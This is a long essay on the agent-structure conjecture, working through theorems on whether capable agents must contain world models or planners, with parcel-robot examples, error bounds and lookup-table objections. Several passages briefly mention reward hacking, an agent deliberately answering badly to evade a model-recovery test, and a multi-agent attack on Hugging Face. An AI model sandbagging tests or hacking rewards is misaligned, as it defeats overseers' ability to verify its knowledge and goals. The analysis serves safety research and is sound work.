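The result does have a consequence for a system's size. There are fewer than 2¹⁹¹ descriptions of at most 190 bits, and each specifies a policy that is optimal in only one of the 2²⁰⁰ environments. So fewer than one environment in 512 has an optimal policy with a description that short. But this is because nearly all of these environments have no pattern to exploit. In a real building, the action "go north" has much the same effect in every corridor, so a short rule might be optimal.

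Harwood, Faustino and Altair write that their result concerns only how much information an internal world model must contain, not what form it must take. They regard the 200 bits as a lower bound on the information in an "implicit" world model. The model is implicit in the sense that an observer can get the information out of the policy even if no part of the policy uses it to make predictions.

### Why more information wouldn't help

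A stronger theorem that guaranteed more bits still wouldn't show how a system organizes its information, because the same amount of information can be organized in many ways. For example, the simplest code for the robot's 4-bit note about the doors uses one bit for each door, so an engineer who wants the robot to treat the laboratory as closed can change a single bit. But any way of numbering the 16 combinations of open and closed doors from 0 to 15 works equally well as a code, and there are about 21 trillion ways to do it. In most of them, no single bit stands for any door. A note in any of these codes carries exactly 4 bits and satisfies Wentworth's repaired theorem.

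For the same reason, a proof that an optimal policy carries 200,000 bits about its environment would show that the policy reflects more of the world, but not that it has a separate model or a planner. The objection that provable results are too weak is therefore right about these theorems. They don't show how a policy is organized internally, and proving a larger number of bits wouldn't change that.

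The theorems differ in what they imply about an agent's internals. The original Good Regulator theorem and the version by Virgo and colleagues only give a way to describe behavior. Touchette and Lloyd's inequality and its extension set a minimum on how much information must pass from a system's inputs to its actions. Harwood, Faustino and Altair's result constrains how compactly one can describe an optimal policy in a typical random environment. Wentworth's repair of the Good Regulator theorem and Nayebi's theorems imply the most about internals, because they establish what a memory must distinguish. A suitable lookup table satisfies all of these theorems, and Flint's sampling planner would too if it performed well enough.

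Knowing the minimum amount of information a network must carry can still help researchers check a claim about that network. Suppose a researcher thinks she has found the only path by which information about the five-bit string reaches the network's output, and she measures 2 bits of information about the string on that path. If the network's score guarantees that at least 3 bits reach the output, she has missed another path. She could learn this without knowing how the network encodes the information.

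A theorem can rule out the lookup table only if it assumes something about how the system works as well as what it achieves. Wentworth's repair already limits the regulator's memory, and without that limit the regulator could store the raw reading from the panel. Altair's cap on length is another such assumption, but measuring information can't establish that the policies short enough to meet the cap keep their models and planners separate.

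## Would the guarantee mean anything for a system of finite size and skill?

Even a theorem about internals could guarantee nothing about any actual model if it held only in a limit, like the maximum that Altair hopes his bound will reach. To know how much the theorem guarantees for her own model, a developer needs a rate, a formula for how quickly the guarantee approaches its limit.

Imagine a theorem that guarantees, for any policy that has performed well for T steps, a degree of agent structure of at least

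max(0, 1 − 10¹²/T).

This bound approaches 1 as T grows, reaching 0.9 after 10¹³ steps and 0.99 after 10¹⁴. But for runs of 10¹² steps or fewer it is 0, which makes it vacuous, because every policy satisfies it. A parcel robot that makes ten decisions a second would have to run for about 3,200 years before the bound rose above zero.

If we replaced 10¹² with 10¹⁰⁰, the limit would still be 1, so a proof of the limit alone doesn't show whether the theorem applies to robots that run for an hour or only to systems that run longer than any real system ever will. Knowing that the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/T wouldn't help, because that is true of both bounds. Altair's cap on description length doesn't rule out such large constants either, because a short program can count its steps and change its behavior after 10¹² of them, a number that takes only a few symbols to write.

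### A theorem about imperfect agents

A proof about capable agents can apply to agents of finite skill, not only in a limit. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that a sufficiently capable agent's choices determine an approximate model of its environment, and they give a formula for the error.

Their environment has finitely many states, and an agent can get from any state to any other. When the agent takes a given action in a given state, each possible next state has a fixed probability. A world model, in their sense, is a list of estimates for these probabilities. An agent is a policy that chooses actions based on a goal and the history so far. It sees the whole state of the environment and never acts at random.

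The simplest goals are to reach a state or take an action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these, and the goal depth n is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. "Go to the mail room, pick up a parcel, then return to the loading bay" has a depth of 3. A goal can also include alternatives, such as mending a machine or finding an engineer, and the agent succeeds if it completes either one. The goal's depth is then the depth of its longest alternative.

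The failure rate δ is the fraction by which an agent's chance of achieving a goal may fall short of the best possible chance. If a perfect agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 54% of the time. This must hold for every goal up to depth n, so δ is 1 if the agent always fails at even one achievable goal in that range.

### How a choice reveals a probability

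Suppose the parcel robot has to push a door that sticks, and each push gets it through with probability 0.3. To recover this number, testers can give the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can turn left first, then push the door on ten separate visits and get through at most k times. Or it can turn right first, then make the same ten pushes and get through more than k times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it can improve its chances only by choosing the likelier alternative, and its first turn shows which one it chose.

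When k is 2, the robot has a 38% chance of getting through at most twice and a 62% chance of getting through more often, so a perfect robot turns right. When k is 3, the chances are 65% and 35%, so it turns left. The testers start with k at 0 and raise it until the robot switches. If it switches at 3, they can infer that the door opens on roughly three pushes in ten. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 would switch at the same point, because 38% is much less than nine tenths of 62%.

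This is only an estimate, because a perfect robot would also switch at 3 if the true probability were anywhere from about 26% to 36%. More pushes narrow the range. A higher failure rate can widen it, because the robot may then choose the less likely alternative when the two are close. A goal with ten pushes has depth 21, because the robot must turn once and then, ten times, reach the door and get a particular result. By asking similar questions about every state, action and next state, the testers can recover the whole model without looking inside the robot.

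### How accurate is the recovered model?

Theorem 1 of the paper covers any agent with a failure rate of at most δ on all goals up to depth n, where n is greater than 1. If P̂ is the estimate of a transition probability P, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If an agent has a failure rate of 0.1, P is 0.5 and the depth n is 50, the error is at most about 0.11, so the estimate lies between 0.39 and 0.61. The guarantee therefore constrains an imperfect agent at a finite depth. Making the error ten times smaller requires goals about a hundred times deeper, and an error of 0.01 needs a depth of about 5,560.

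At depth 50, making the agent perfect lowers the bound only slightly, to 0.10. A failure rate of 0.99 gives a bound of about 1, which is vacuous because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

### Rare events

For less likely events, the bound is smaller in absolute terms but larger compared with the probability itself. These are the figures for a failure rate of 0.1:

| True probability | Bound on the error at depth 50 | Depth needed for an error of at most a tenth of the probability |
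|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | about 220 |
| 0.1 | 0.064 | about 2,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.021 | about 22,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.0067 | about 222,000 |

When an event has a 1% chance of happening, the error bound at depth 50 is about twice that probability, so the estimate could be zero. A goal of depth 50 has room for 24 attempts. The event probably won't happen in any of them, so a perfect agent bets that it won't, just as it would if the event were impossible. It makes the same bet for any probability below about 2.8%.

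An imperfect agent can ignore even more. Suppose the robot has a completely safe route but instead takes a route with a 1% chance of disaster, and does this ten times in a row. It still succeeds just over 90% of the time, which is within an allowed failure rate of 0.1. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with imperfect skill or limited goal depth need to learn only the more common transitions.

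This matters for safety because an accident that is unlikely on any one attempt can be very likely over many attempts. If a door has a 1% chance of crushing someone's hand each time the robot uses it, the chance of an injury within 200 uses is 87%. At depth 50, the theorem allows a recovered model in which the 1% chance is recorded as zero. Anyone who checked the robot's plans against this model would approve all 200 uses.

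Faster error rates help less with rare events. For small δ and large n, Richens and colleagues show that the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n, but only if the agent makes enough attempts for the event to happen many times. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, which also covers agents that act randomly or see only part of their environment, gets an error of order (log n)/n from simpler goals. But its method still rounds the probabilities of the rarest events down to zero. With 1,000 repetitions and a perfect agent, it does this for any probability below about 0.5%.

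Testers could learn more by asking different questions. If the robot could toss a fair coin, they could let it choose between two goals: one accident at the door, or seven heads in a row (a 1 in 128 chance). Its choice would indicate whether an accident is more or less likely than about 0.8%. But they could rely on its choice only if the robot were nearly as good as possible at goals that even a perfect agent fails about 99% of the time, and checking that would take many thousands of trials.

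### Can the failure rate stay fixed as goals get deeper?

For any failure rate below 1, the bound in Theorem 1 goes to zero as the goal depth n grows. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that achieves deep enough goals must have learned a highly accurate world model, even if it often fails. Their conclusion assumes that the failure rate stays the same as the goals get deeper.

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any failure rate below 1, an imperfect agent will exceed that rate on some deep enough goal. The proof covers only agents that choose each action from the current state and the goal, without remembering earlier steps, but small errors can also add up for agents with memory.

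For example, suppose each extra sub-goal cuts an agent's chance of success by 1% compared with a perfect agent's. Its failure rate at depth n is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For P = 0.5, the bound in Theorem 1 falls to about 0.12 near depth 100 and then rises again, because the growing failure rate outweighs the benefit of deeper goals. For the bound to reach 0.01, each sub-goal could cut the chance of success by at most about 1 in 13,600, so the theorem guarantees that such an agent has an accurate model only if it is nearly perfect at every step.

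Lu and colleagues get around this by certifying one transition at a time. The robot may get hopelessly lost in the basement and still be reliable at the laboratory door, and its failures in the basement don't weaken the guarantee for the door. Their bound on the error is

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ),

for failure rates below 0.5. In their simulations at depth 100, it guaranteed an error of at most 0.67%, compared with 5.31% from Theorem 1. They also tried certification in a maze with 625 states. When the key and door that an agent needed were at certified transitions, it reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they put the objects for another task at uncertified transitions, it often got stuck in loops.

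However, before testers can certify a transition, they need to know its true probability or have a good estimate of it. The method therefore checks what an agent has learned about parts of the world that people already understand. The new bound doesn't solve the problem of rare events either. With a failure rate of 0.1, a probability of 0.01 and a depth of 50, the bound is about 0.013, which is still larger than the probability.

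### Agents that look only one step ahead

Theorem 1 guarantees nothing useful about agents that can achieve only goals of depth 1. Theorem 2 shows that no better proof could change this for myopic agents, whose goals must all come true at the next step. Even if a myopic agent is perfect at every such goal, its choices can't be used to bound any individual transition probability.

Suppose the robot turns left whenever its goal is to be in the corridor at the next step. This shows that turning left is at least as likely to get it there as turning right, but both could work 1% or 99% of the time. To prove the theorem, Richens and colleagues consider environments in which every action has the same effect. Every choice is then optimal, so any pattern of choices is compatible with any probability.

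This is compatible with Harwood, Faustino and Altair's result, since their 200 bits reveal only which action is best in each state. Theorem 2 also supports Wentworth's requirement that a system steer *far-away* parts of the world, because a system that only had to get the next step right wouldn't need a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense.

### Testing agents that break the assumptions

Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of their method on agents that don't meet the theorem's conditions. They generated a random environment with 20 states, 5 actions, and at most 5 possible results for each action in each state. They trained ten agents at each of 11 amounts of training, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration. At every amount of training and every depth, the failure rate was 1 on some goals. A failure rate of 1 makes the formula in Theorem 1 divide by zero,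 so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents.

Good average performance was still enough for the method to work in this environment. With questions of depth up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The researchers also measured the greatest depth at which an agent's *average* failure rate stayed within 0.04. The error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of this depth, much as Theorem 1 would predict for agents that met its conditions.

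Asking deeper questions eventually stopped reducing the error. For the agents with the most training, the error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200, and was still 0.031 at depth 600. The agents' own estimates were probably off by about that much. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times on average, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries typically gives an error of about 0.03.

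The experiment is weaker evidence about agents without an explicit world model, because all the agents in it learned one from their random steps and used it to plan. The recovery method had access only to the agents' choices, so the result shows that it can recover an existing model from those choices, but not that a network trained without a world model will acquire one.

### What could safety researchers do with a recovered model?

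In *General agents need world models*, a poster about the work, Richens, Abel and colleagues say that people could use a recovered model to verify an agent's plans and behavior. According to the paper, several proposals for AI safety require an accurate model of the environment, but capable agents may soon act in domains that people can't model. The theorem provides a way to get the model from the agent. The guarantee also improves as the agent gets better at long goals, which is when problems such as reward hacking (earning reward in ways the developers didn't intend) become more serious.

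The proposal gives developers a way to use the theorem, which a result that held only in the limit would not. But to check a plan, they must know what the plan is, or at least what the agent is trying to achieve. The method assumes that the agent pursues whatever goal the testers give it, so testers can't use it to discover the agent's own goals. An agent that deliberately chose badly on some of the questions would have a high failure rate on those goals, and the guarantee wouldn't apply.

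The method would also take too long in most real environments. The environment with 20 states has 2,000 transition probabilities, and each takes several questions to estimate. A building with 20 doors that can each be open or closed has more than a million states, so there are about a trillion pairs of states to ask about for each action. Richens and colleagues call for algorithms that scale better.

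They also draw a conclusion about capability that doesn't depend on running the method. If an agent's choices determine an accurate model of its environment, training the agent must be at least as hard as learning that model. Developers therefore can't avoid the difficulty of modelling the world by training an agent without an explicit model. This would limit how reliably any agent could pursue long goals in a domain too unpredictable to learn. The limit is weaker for agents that only need to do well on average, since the theorem doesn't cover them.

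### The lookup table passes again

Theorem 1 applies to any agent that performs well enough, regardless of its architecture or training. This is useful to someone who has no access to a model's weights, but it also means that a lookup table copied from a planner yields the same world model as the planner. Richens and colleagues say they have shown only that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

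The table needn't be enormous, because the proof uses only a small set of goals. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, with 24 attempts at each of the 2,000 transitions, the table needs about 48,000 stored first moves. After its first move, the agent only has to keep returning to the right state and taking the right action there. It can do this with another 400 entries, one for each combination of current state and destination. In one sense this table contains a world model, since its entries record every transition probability to within a few percentage points, but no part of it searches for a plan.

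An agent that could achieve every possible goal of the same depth would need a far larger table. The number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, according to *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, so nobody could build such a table. Any real agent with that ability would have to be a much shorter program. Theorem 1 doesn't show that this program must be a planner, because the theorem includes no limit on size. Altair's formalism does include one, but his ε still has no formula, so nobody can calculate how much agent structure a given size and level of performance would guarantee.

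## Would the assumptions hold for models that are trained?

Even if Altair's ε had a formula, a developer could rely on it only for a model that met the theorem's assumptions. Nobody knows yet what a proof of the conjecture would assume, but existing theorems are a reasonable guide. The table below compares the assumptions Richens and colleagues made with a language model that works as a coding agent, reading files, running commands and editing a company's software.

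| Assumption | The coding agent |
|---|---|
| The agent sees the whole state of its environment. | It sees only the text in its context, which leaves out most of the company's files. |
| The environment has finitely many states. | This is true of any computer, but there are far too many states to list. |
| The agent can get from any state to any other. | If it deletes the only copy of a file, it can't get the file back. |
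| The environment always responds to actions in the same way. | Colleagues rewrite the software, and other companies update theirs. |
| The agent never acts at random. | It usually draws each token at random from several likely ones. |
| The agent is separate from its environment. | Its instructions and notes may be files that it can edit. |
| The agent comes close to the best possible result on every goal up to some depth. | It may fail completely at some achievable goals. |

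A model's randomness is easy to remove, because developers can make it always choose its most likely token. Irreversible actions are a bigger problem, because testers can estimate how often a door opens only if the robot can return to it and push it again. Sokoban also has irreversible moves, yet networks that play it do contain planners. The theorem doesn't apply when one of its assumptions fails, but its conclusion may still be true.

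### Hidden states and random actions

In February 2026, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* dropped two of the assumptions, that the agent never acts at random and that it sees everything. Allowing random actions doesn't weaken the result much. The agent's failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives in every test reveals nothing and still succeeds at least half as often as possible. The bound on the error also rises, from 0.11 to 0.19 for a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of depth 49.

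Hidden states add nothing further to the bound because the test with the sticking door has no time limit. A robot without any sensors can place its bet with its first turn, then wander at random until it has pushed the door ten times. To bet well, it needs to know the odds that the door opens, but not where the door is or when it has reached the door.

Cifuentes points out that such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has, and that the result might fail if agents were penalized for being slow. The result does fail if the goals are about what the agent observes, because an agent that receives the same observation everywhere can be perfect at those goals without knowing any of the transition probabilities. To use the theorem, testers therefore have to set goals about hidden facts and check whether the agent achieved them, which is possible in a simulation but often not outside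 one.

Nayebi explains why hidden states usually prevent testers from working out how the environment really works. Suppose the door opens on 10% of pushes in damp air and 50% in dry air, and the air is equally likely to be damp or dry at each push. A robot that can't sense the damp gets through 30% of the time, as it would with a door that opens on 30% of pushes whether the air is damp or dry. Its bets would be the same for both doors, so testers can't tell from them whether it knows about the damp.

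One way around this is to recover only what the agent can observe. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav, ICML 2026) assumes that testers can reset the environment and so put the agent through the same history repeatedly. It shows that an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations. Instead of an exact reset, testers can accept a situation in which the agent's beliefs should be roughly the same. The error then grows slightly, but they need exponentially fewer samples.

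Developers can often meet this condition during testing, since they can restore a coding agent's virtual machine from a saved copy, but they can't undo the effect of an email that customers have already read. The requirement that the agent be optimal is harder to meet.

### Good performance on average

Nayebi doesn't assume that the agent performs well on every goal, only that it performs well on average over a set of test goals. This is much closer to what developers measure. When the agent can observe its whole environment, this assumption bounds the average error in the recovered probabilities. But part of the bound doesn't shrink as goals get deeper, and that part is always larger than the agent's average failure rate.

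This makes the guarantee weak in large environments. With 20 states, the transition probabilities average 0.05, so someone who guessed zero for all of them would have an average error of 0.05. For an agent with an average failure rate of 0.1, the theorem guarantees less accuracy than that. This is partly because of the tests. Most transitions are rare, so a robot that always bets on "at most k times", whatever k is, will usually be right. Its average failure rate is below 0.05 although it knows nothing about the environment. With a million states, the failure rate would have to be below one in a million before the theorem guaranteed more accuracy than a list of zeros. The average failure rate is therefore informative only if the tests concentrate on bets that are hard to get right. Nayebi accepts that tasks can force an agent to represent only the distinctions they test.

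Richens and colleagues also suggest dealing with imperfect agents by assuming that an agent plans well according to its own model of the world, whether or not that model is accurate. The same method then recovers the agent's own model, including its mistakes. This result would be more useful to a developer who wants to know what an agent believes, but the approach assumes that the agent has a world model, which is what the conjecture is supposed to establish.

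### Doing well when conditions change

These theorems vary the agent's goals and keep the environment fixed. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) instead proves that an agent which keeps doing well at one task under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model, which specifies which things influence which and how strongly.

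Suppose the parcel robot decides each morning whether to take a key, and it is right if it takes the key on days when the mail room is locked and leaves it on other days. The caretaker locks the room on 20% of days. Testers tell the robot that they will lock the room themselves on a fraction q of days, chosen at random, and leave it to the caretaker on the rest. The chance that the room is locked is now q + 0.2(1 − q), which reaches one half when q is 0.375. If the robot starts taking the key at that point, the testers can work out that it knew the caretaker's rate of 20%. The proof uses many such switching points to recover every influence on the outcome, including influences the agent can't see.

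The agent must do well under every change of this kind to any variable, although it may know what the change is. If it does slightly worse than the best possible, the recovered model may miss the weaker causal links. The theorem also requires that the agent's decision not affect the environment. For example, taking a key doesn't affect whether the room is locked. The theorem therefore currently covers classifiers and forecasters but not systems whose decisions change their environment, though Richens and Everitt expect that someone can extend it.

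Training probably doesn't produce this much robustness. The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits predicted them well but relied on rules of thumb when the tasks changed. Richens and Everitt themselves warn that rewarding an agent across many environments gives it a reason to learn a causal model but doesn't ensure that it can. If the corridor lights are off whenever the mail room is locked, records of both won't show whether the lock controls the lights or the lights control the lock. An agent trained only on those records would have to guess what happens when somebody changes the lock or the lights.

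### Where does a language model end?

All these theorems assume that one can say which part of the world is the agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the difficulties of describing agents that are part of the world they act on. Such an agent's model has to fit inside the world it models. The agent must also reason about itself as a physical system whose parts can change and work against one another.

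With language models, the boundary is unclear for more ordinary reasons. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a language-model agent as a trained network plus a runtime, the conventional software that turns the network's text into actions. The runtime writes the prompts, stores the memory, controls access to tools, and determines when to retry or stop. The same network can be reliable with one runtime and unstable with another, and even a small change in prompt format can change what it does.

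If the agent is only the network, its notes and tools belong to the environment. A theorem would then describe the network's internals, which is what interpretability researchers want. But every new runtime would be a new environment, so good results in the developers' test runtime might not satisfy the theorem's premise for the runtime their customers use.

If the agent is the network and the runtime together, the planner might not be in the network. It could be a route-finding program that the network calls, or a loop in the runtime that generates ten plans with the network and keeps the best. In either case, a researcher who searched the network's weights because of the theorem would not find the planner there.

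It is harder to decide what counts as the policy when many copies of a model work together. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents, most of them running on the same model, worked together by exchanging messages. If the policy is one agent, the others are part of its environment, which changes as they learn from each other. That environment also contains copies of the policy, so researchers can't fix a class of environments before asking which policies do well in it. If the policy is the whole group, its plan could be spread across the messages without any one agent holding all of it.

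The boundary also affects Altair's cap on description length. A short program with an internet connection can look up answers in an enormous table that somebody else stores. The cap rules out such a program only if the program's length includes everything it can read, which for a model with a search tool means much of the web.

### Filtering is not training

Even with a clear boundary, the proposed theorems describe a different process from training. They filter policies by length and performance. Gradient descent instead starts from one random network and improves it step by step, so it reaches only some of the policies that would pass the filter.

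Training may reach only some of the policies that pass the filter. That would matter for Wentworth's version, in which a passing policy is only very likely to contain a planner, but not for Altair's hoped-for bound, which covers every passing policy. Suppose 1,000 policies pass and 990 of them contain planners. If training can reach only 20 of the 1,000, those 20 could include all 10 that lack planners.

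The bias could make the conjecture more or less likely to hold for trained networks. A route-finder is little use without a map to search, whereas one more rule about one corridor helps immediately, so training by small improvements might produce a collection of rules instead of a planner. The Sokoban networks show that it can also produce a planner. Training might never find a strange, compact program that performs well without planning, in which case the conjecture could be true of trained networks even if it is false of short programs in general.

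Language models also go through a long first stage of training that scores them on predicting text, not on steering anything. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* notes that much of this text records what people did after they had solved a problem and corrected their mistakes. A model can learn to reproduce their solutions without acquiring the process that produced them, much as an engineer can fill a table by copying a planner. Later training on tasks does reward results, but it starts from a network that can already draw on these solutions.

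### What a size limit excludes

A size limit easily rules out a table covering every possible case. With one-bit observations, the number of rows roughly doubles at each step and reaches about 2.2 trillion after 40 steps. The largest Qwen-3 model that researchers tested for planning has 14 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, those parameters take up 224 billion bits, enough for a table that covers 36 steps with one bit per row.

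But a token carries far more than one bit. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the same space could hold a one-token reply to every two-token prompt. Covering every three-token prompt would take about 76,000 times as much space, so a model that gives sensible replies to long prompts can't be a complete table.

A table could still pass every test if it had a row for each test. In February 2025, the post *Ruling out lookup tables* calculated how many tests are enough to exclude this. Let m be the number of entries in the table, counting inputs and outputs separately, and let nᵢ be the number of times the i-th distinct entry appears. Even with the most efficient code, the table takes up at least

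n₁ log₂(m/n₁) + n₂ log₂(m/n₂) + …

bits. If no entry appears twice, this is m log₂ m. For a program of a million bits, the table becomes too big at about 63,000 entries, so about 31,500 correct answers rule it out.

By the same formula, ruling out a table in the 14-billion-parameter model would take about 3.4 billion correct answers, far more than the number of questions in any ordinary benchmark. The model's ability to answer questions people wrote after its training ended is better evidence that it isn't a table. That evidence depends on where the tests come from, so a theorem based only on size and score would leave it out.

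The formula also assumes that the table stores its inputs. A table with a row for every possible input, in a fixed order, doesn't need to store them, because each row's position identifies its input. With one-bit outputs, a million bits can hold a million such rows, whereas the formula gives a limit of about 53,000.

The post calls its result a "very weak" selection theorem because a program that isn't a table could be almost anything else. For example, a short program can correctly square the last digit of any whole number by finding the digit and looking up its square in a ten-row table. The post counts this as really computing the function because the first step captures something about how the function works. A commenter objected that nearly all real programs mix calculation with lookup, and that a program's algorithm almost always matters more than whether it is a table. This is right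 for the conjecture, because excluding tables is only the first step towards showing that there is a planner.

Bundles of heuristics are much harder to exclude than tables because one rule can cover many cases. In a building with 20 doors, a rule that specifies the state of only five applies to 32,768 combinations of open and shut doors. Thirty-two such rules can cover every combination. Even if each rule took 1,000 bits, the 14-billion-parameter model would have room for 224 million of them.

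Five doors may not be enough to choose a good route, and a theorem could require environments so varied that the rules no longer fit within the size limit. But if the environments have too little pattern, short planners fail too. In the random environments that Harwood, Faustino and Altair studied, hardly any optimal policy has a description much shorter than its lookup table. A size limit would separate planners from heuristics only in environments between these extremes, and nobody has shown that the tasks people give AI models fall in that range.

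### Does one realistic framework suffice?

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth responds to worries about assumptions by arguing that a useful proof needs only one framework that plausibly applies to the real world. He thinks a proof can rely on the world's regularities, such as the limited speed at which information travels. Without some assumption of this kind, one could "prove" that learning is impossible, because a learner that allows for every possible pattern would need exponentially many examples.

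A theorem needn't cover every conceivable environment, and the failure of one set of assumptions is not evidence against the conjecture. But a single framework has to include every feature the application needs, and researchers have so far relaxed only a few assumptions at a time. Richens and Everitt allow the environment to change but don't allow the agent to affect it. Cifuentes allows the agent to affect an environment it can't fully see, but the environment must always respond in the same way. A framework for coding agents has to allow the agent to affect its environment and also allow the environment's responses to change. Wentworth also wants the framework to describe neural networks without growing exponentially, because a theorem about internal structure has to represent the internals.

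Deciding whether a framework "plausibly applies" takes some judgment, but experiments can help. When Richens and colleagues tested agents that violated their assumptions, the recovery method still worked well on average. Researchers could test a structure theorem similarly by training small networks that only roughly meet its conditions and checking how often they contain the predicted parts.

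## Is the problem worth research effort?

Researchers can't run an experiment like that until they have a structure theorem to test, and seven years after Garrabrant asked his question, they still don't have one. Whether they should keep trying depends on what they could learn. A proof would help someone decide whether to keep searching a network for a planner, although it wouldn't reveal the planner's goal. A disproof would also be informative, and the attempt might produce clearer concepts even if nobody settles the conjecture.

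### What would count as a disproof?

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair considers a disproof, which would show that a policy can perform robustly well without being agent-structured at all. He calls this possibility "equally exciting" because he expects either answer to make him less confused about agents.

Altair's bound would be easier to refute than Wentworth's claim. The bound covers every policy that is short enough and performs well enough, so a single one with no agent structure would raise ε to 1 at that length and level of performance. The limit Altair hopes for would fail only if such policies kept appearing as runs grew longer and performance approached the ideal. Wentworth claims only that a planner is very likely, so a handful of exceptions among a billion policies wouldn't refute his claim.

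Wentworth also wants a disproof to rule out every framework that plausibly applies to the real world, as Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem did for arithmetic. Gödel showed that some true statements can't be proved in one formal system for arithmetic, and his method also works for any consistent system of checkable axioms that can express enough arithmetic.

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth predicts that people will offer disproofs based on Rice's theorem. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does, such as whether it eventually delivers a parcel. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can take any program's code and always determine correctly whether the program has it.

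To see why, suppose we had a checker that could determine whether any given robot controller eventually delivers a parcel. For any program X, we could write a controller that runs X without moving, then delivers a parcel if X finishes. Checking this controller would tell us whether X finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

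The supposed disproof starts from the assumptions that a procedure can detect agent-like structure by reading a program's code, and that a program has this structure exactly when it behaves like an agent. The procedure could then determine from the code whether any given program behaves like an agent, which is impossible by Rice's theorem. So no detectable structure matches agent-like behavior exactly across all programs.

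This is correct, but the conjecture only claims that agent-like behavior implies agent-like structure, not the reverse. Every program that behaves like an agent could contain a planner without contradicting Rice's theorem, as long as some programs with planners don't behave like agents. The theorem also depends on unlimited running time. If a policy must choose each action within a fixed time, a tester could in principle run it on all 1,048,576 sequences of 20 one-bit observations and see what it does. Wentworth replies that real agents and environments aren't arbitrary programs.

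Altair lists "agent structure is formally undecidable" among the results someone might prove. This would mean that no algorithm could tell, for every system, whether it contains a planner. It wouldn't disprove the claim that agent-like behavior implies agent-like structure, because every capable system might still contain a planner. Researchers might also still have reliable ways to find planners in the networks they train.

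A physical counterexample wouldn't depend on any mathematical framework. One reader of Wentworth's post suggested a black hole, which draws distant matter into a small set of states without a world model. Another asked whether one system that steers without modelling or planning would be enough for a counterexample. The reply was that it could be in principle, but might only reveal something missing from the description of the problem.

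Adding conditions to rule out counterexamples is reasonable while the definitions are unfinished, since some counterexamples, such as black holes, are not the kind of system the conjecture is meant to cover. But if every counterexample leads to another condition, nothing can count against the conjecture, and a funder can't tell slow progress from failure. Researchers could reduce this risk by saying in advance what sort of compact, capable program would change their minds.

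### Would a disproof be good news?

The answer depends on the counterexample. Suppose Flint tangled his sampling planner so thoroughly that nobody could separate its modelling from its planning. It would still find the plans an ordinary planner finds, including the shortcut through the laboratory, so it would be no safer. Engineers could no longer inspect or replace its goal. And a developer who searched a model for a planner and found none would have little reason to feel reassured.

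Suppose somebody showed that a robot with a compact set of reflexes can deliver parcels in a wide variety of buildings, and that no part of it accepts new goals. Tampering or a training accident could make this robot fail, but couldn't easily redirect all its skill to another task. Developers might then prefer to build systems like this.

If a disproof showed that a system without a planner can behave like an agent, researchers would still need a way to train one, which the disproof might not provide. They would also have to check what outcomes its reflexes produce in unfamiliar situations, because a system without a planner can still steer robustly toward a bad outcome. A disproof would therefore be most useful if it came with an example that people could build and test.

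### Clearer concepts

Garrabrant suggested from the start that trying to make the implication true might help settle what its terms should mean. For example, one commenter replying to his question proposed that agent-like behavior means taking actions that make some consequence likelier than chance, provided that one can specify the consequence in advance. Another asked whether a star would qualify. The first commenter said no, because anyone who names shining as the star's goal has watched what the star does and chosen the goal to match. This answer improves the definition by explaining why a goal has to be more than a description of what happened. But the commenter also noticed that each refinement brought the claim closer to the tautology X = X.

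Another reply was to change the premise and conjecture that every *short proof* of agentic behavior identifies an agentic architecture. A huge lookup table might behave perfectly, but if it has no pattern to exploit, the only way to prove that it does may be to check every row. That proof would be too long to meet the premise, so the conjecture would exclude the table without limiting program length.

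Altair hopes for something more decisive, and compares it to Claude Shannon's definition of information. Shannon listed three properties that any measure of uncertainty should have, then proved that only one formula has them all, apart from the choice of units. The measure should change smoothly with the probabilities, rise with the number of equally likely options, and be the same whether someone learns the answer all at once or in stages. (Altair counts four axioms, but Shannon's 1948 paper lists these three.)

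For example, suppose half of all parcels go to the mail room, a third to the office and a sixth to the laboratory. The robot can learn the destination in one message. Or it can first learn whether the parcel is for the mail room and, if not, which of the other two places it is for. The second message is necessary only half the time, so the total uncertainty should satisfy

H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + ½ H(2/3, 1/3).

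The entropy formula gives 1.46 bits on the left and 1 + 0.46 bits on the right. Altair suggests that if a simple and intuitive criterion of robust optimization implied one particular structure, people would have a similarly strong reason to define an agent by that structure.

The comparison also shows that such a theorem would not be enough to justify its definition of agent structure. Shannon wrote that his derivation of entropy was not necessary for the theory, and that the real justification of his definitions lay in their implications. Entropy became indispensable because it determines, for instance, how far one can compress a message. A definition of agent structure would need similar successes, such as predicting which networks an engineer can redirect to a new goal.

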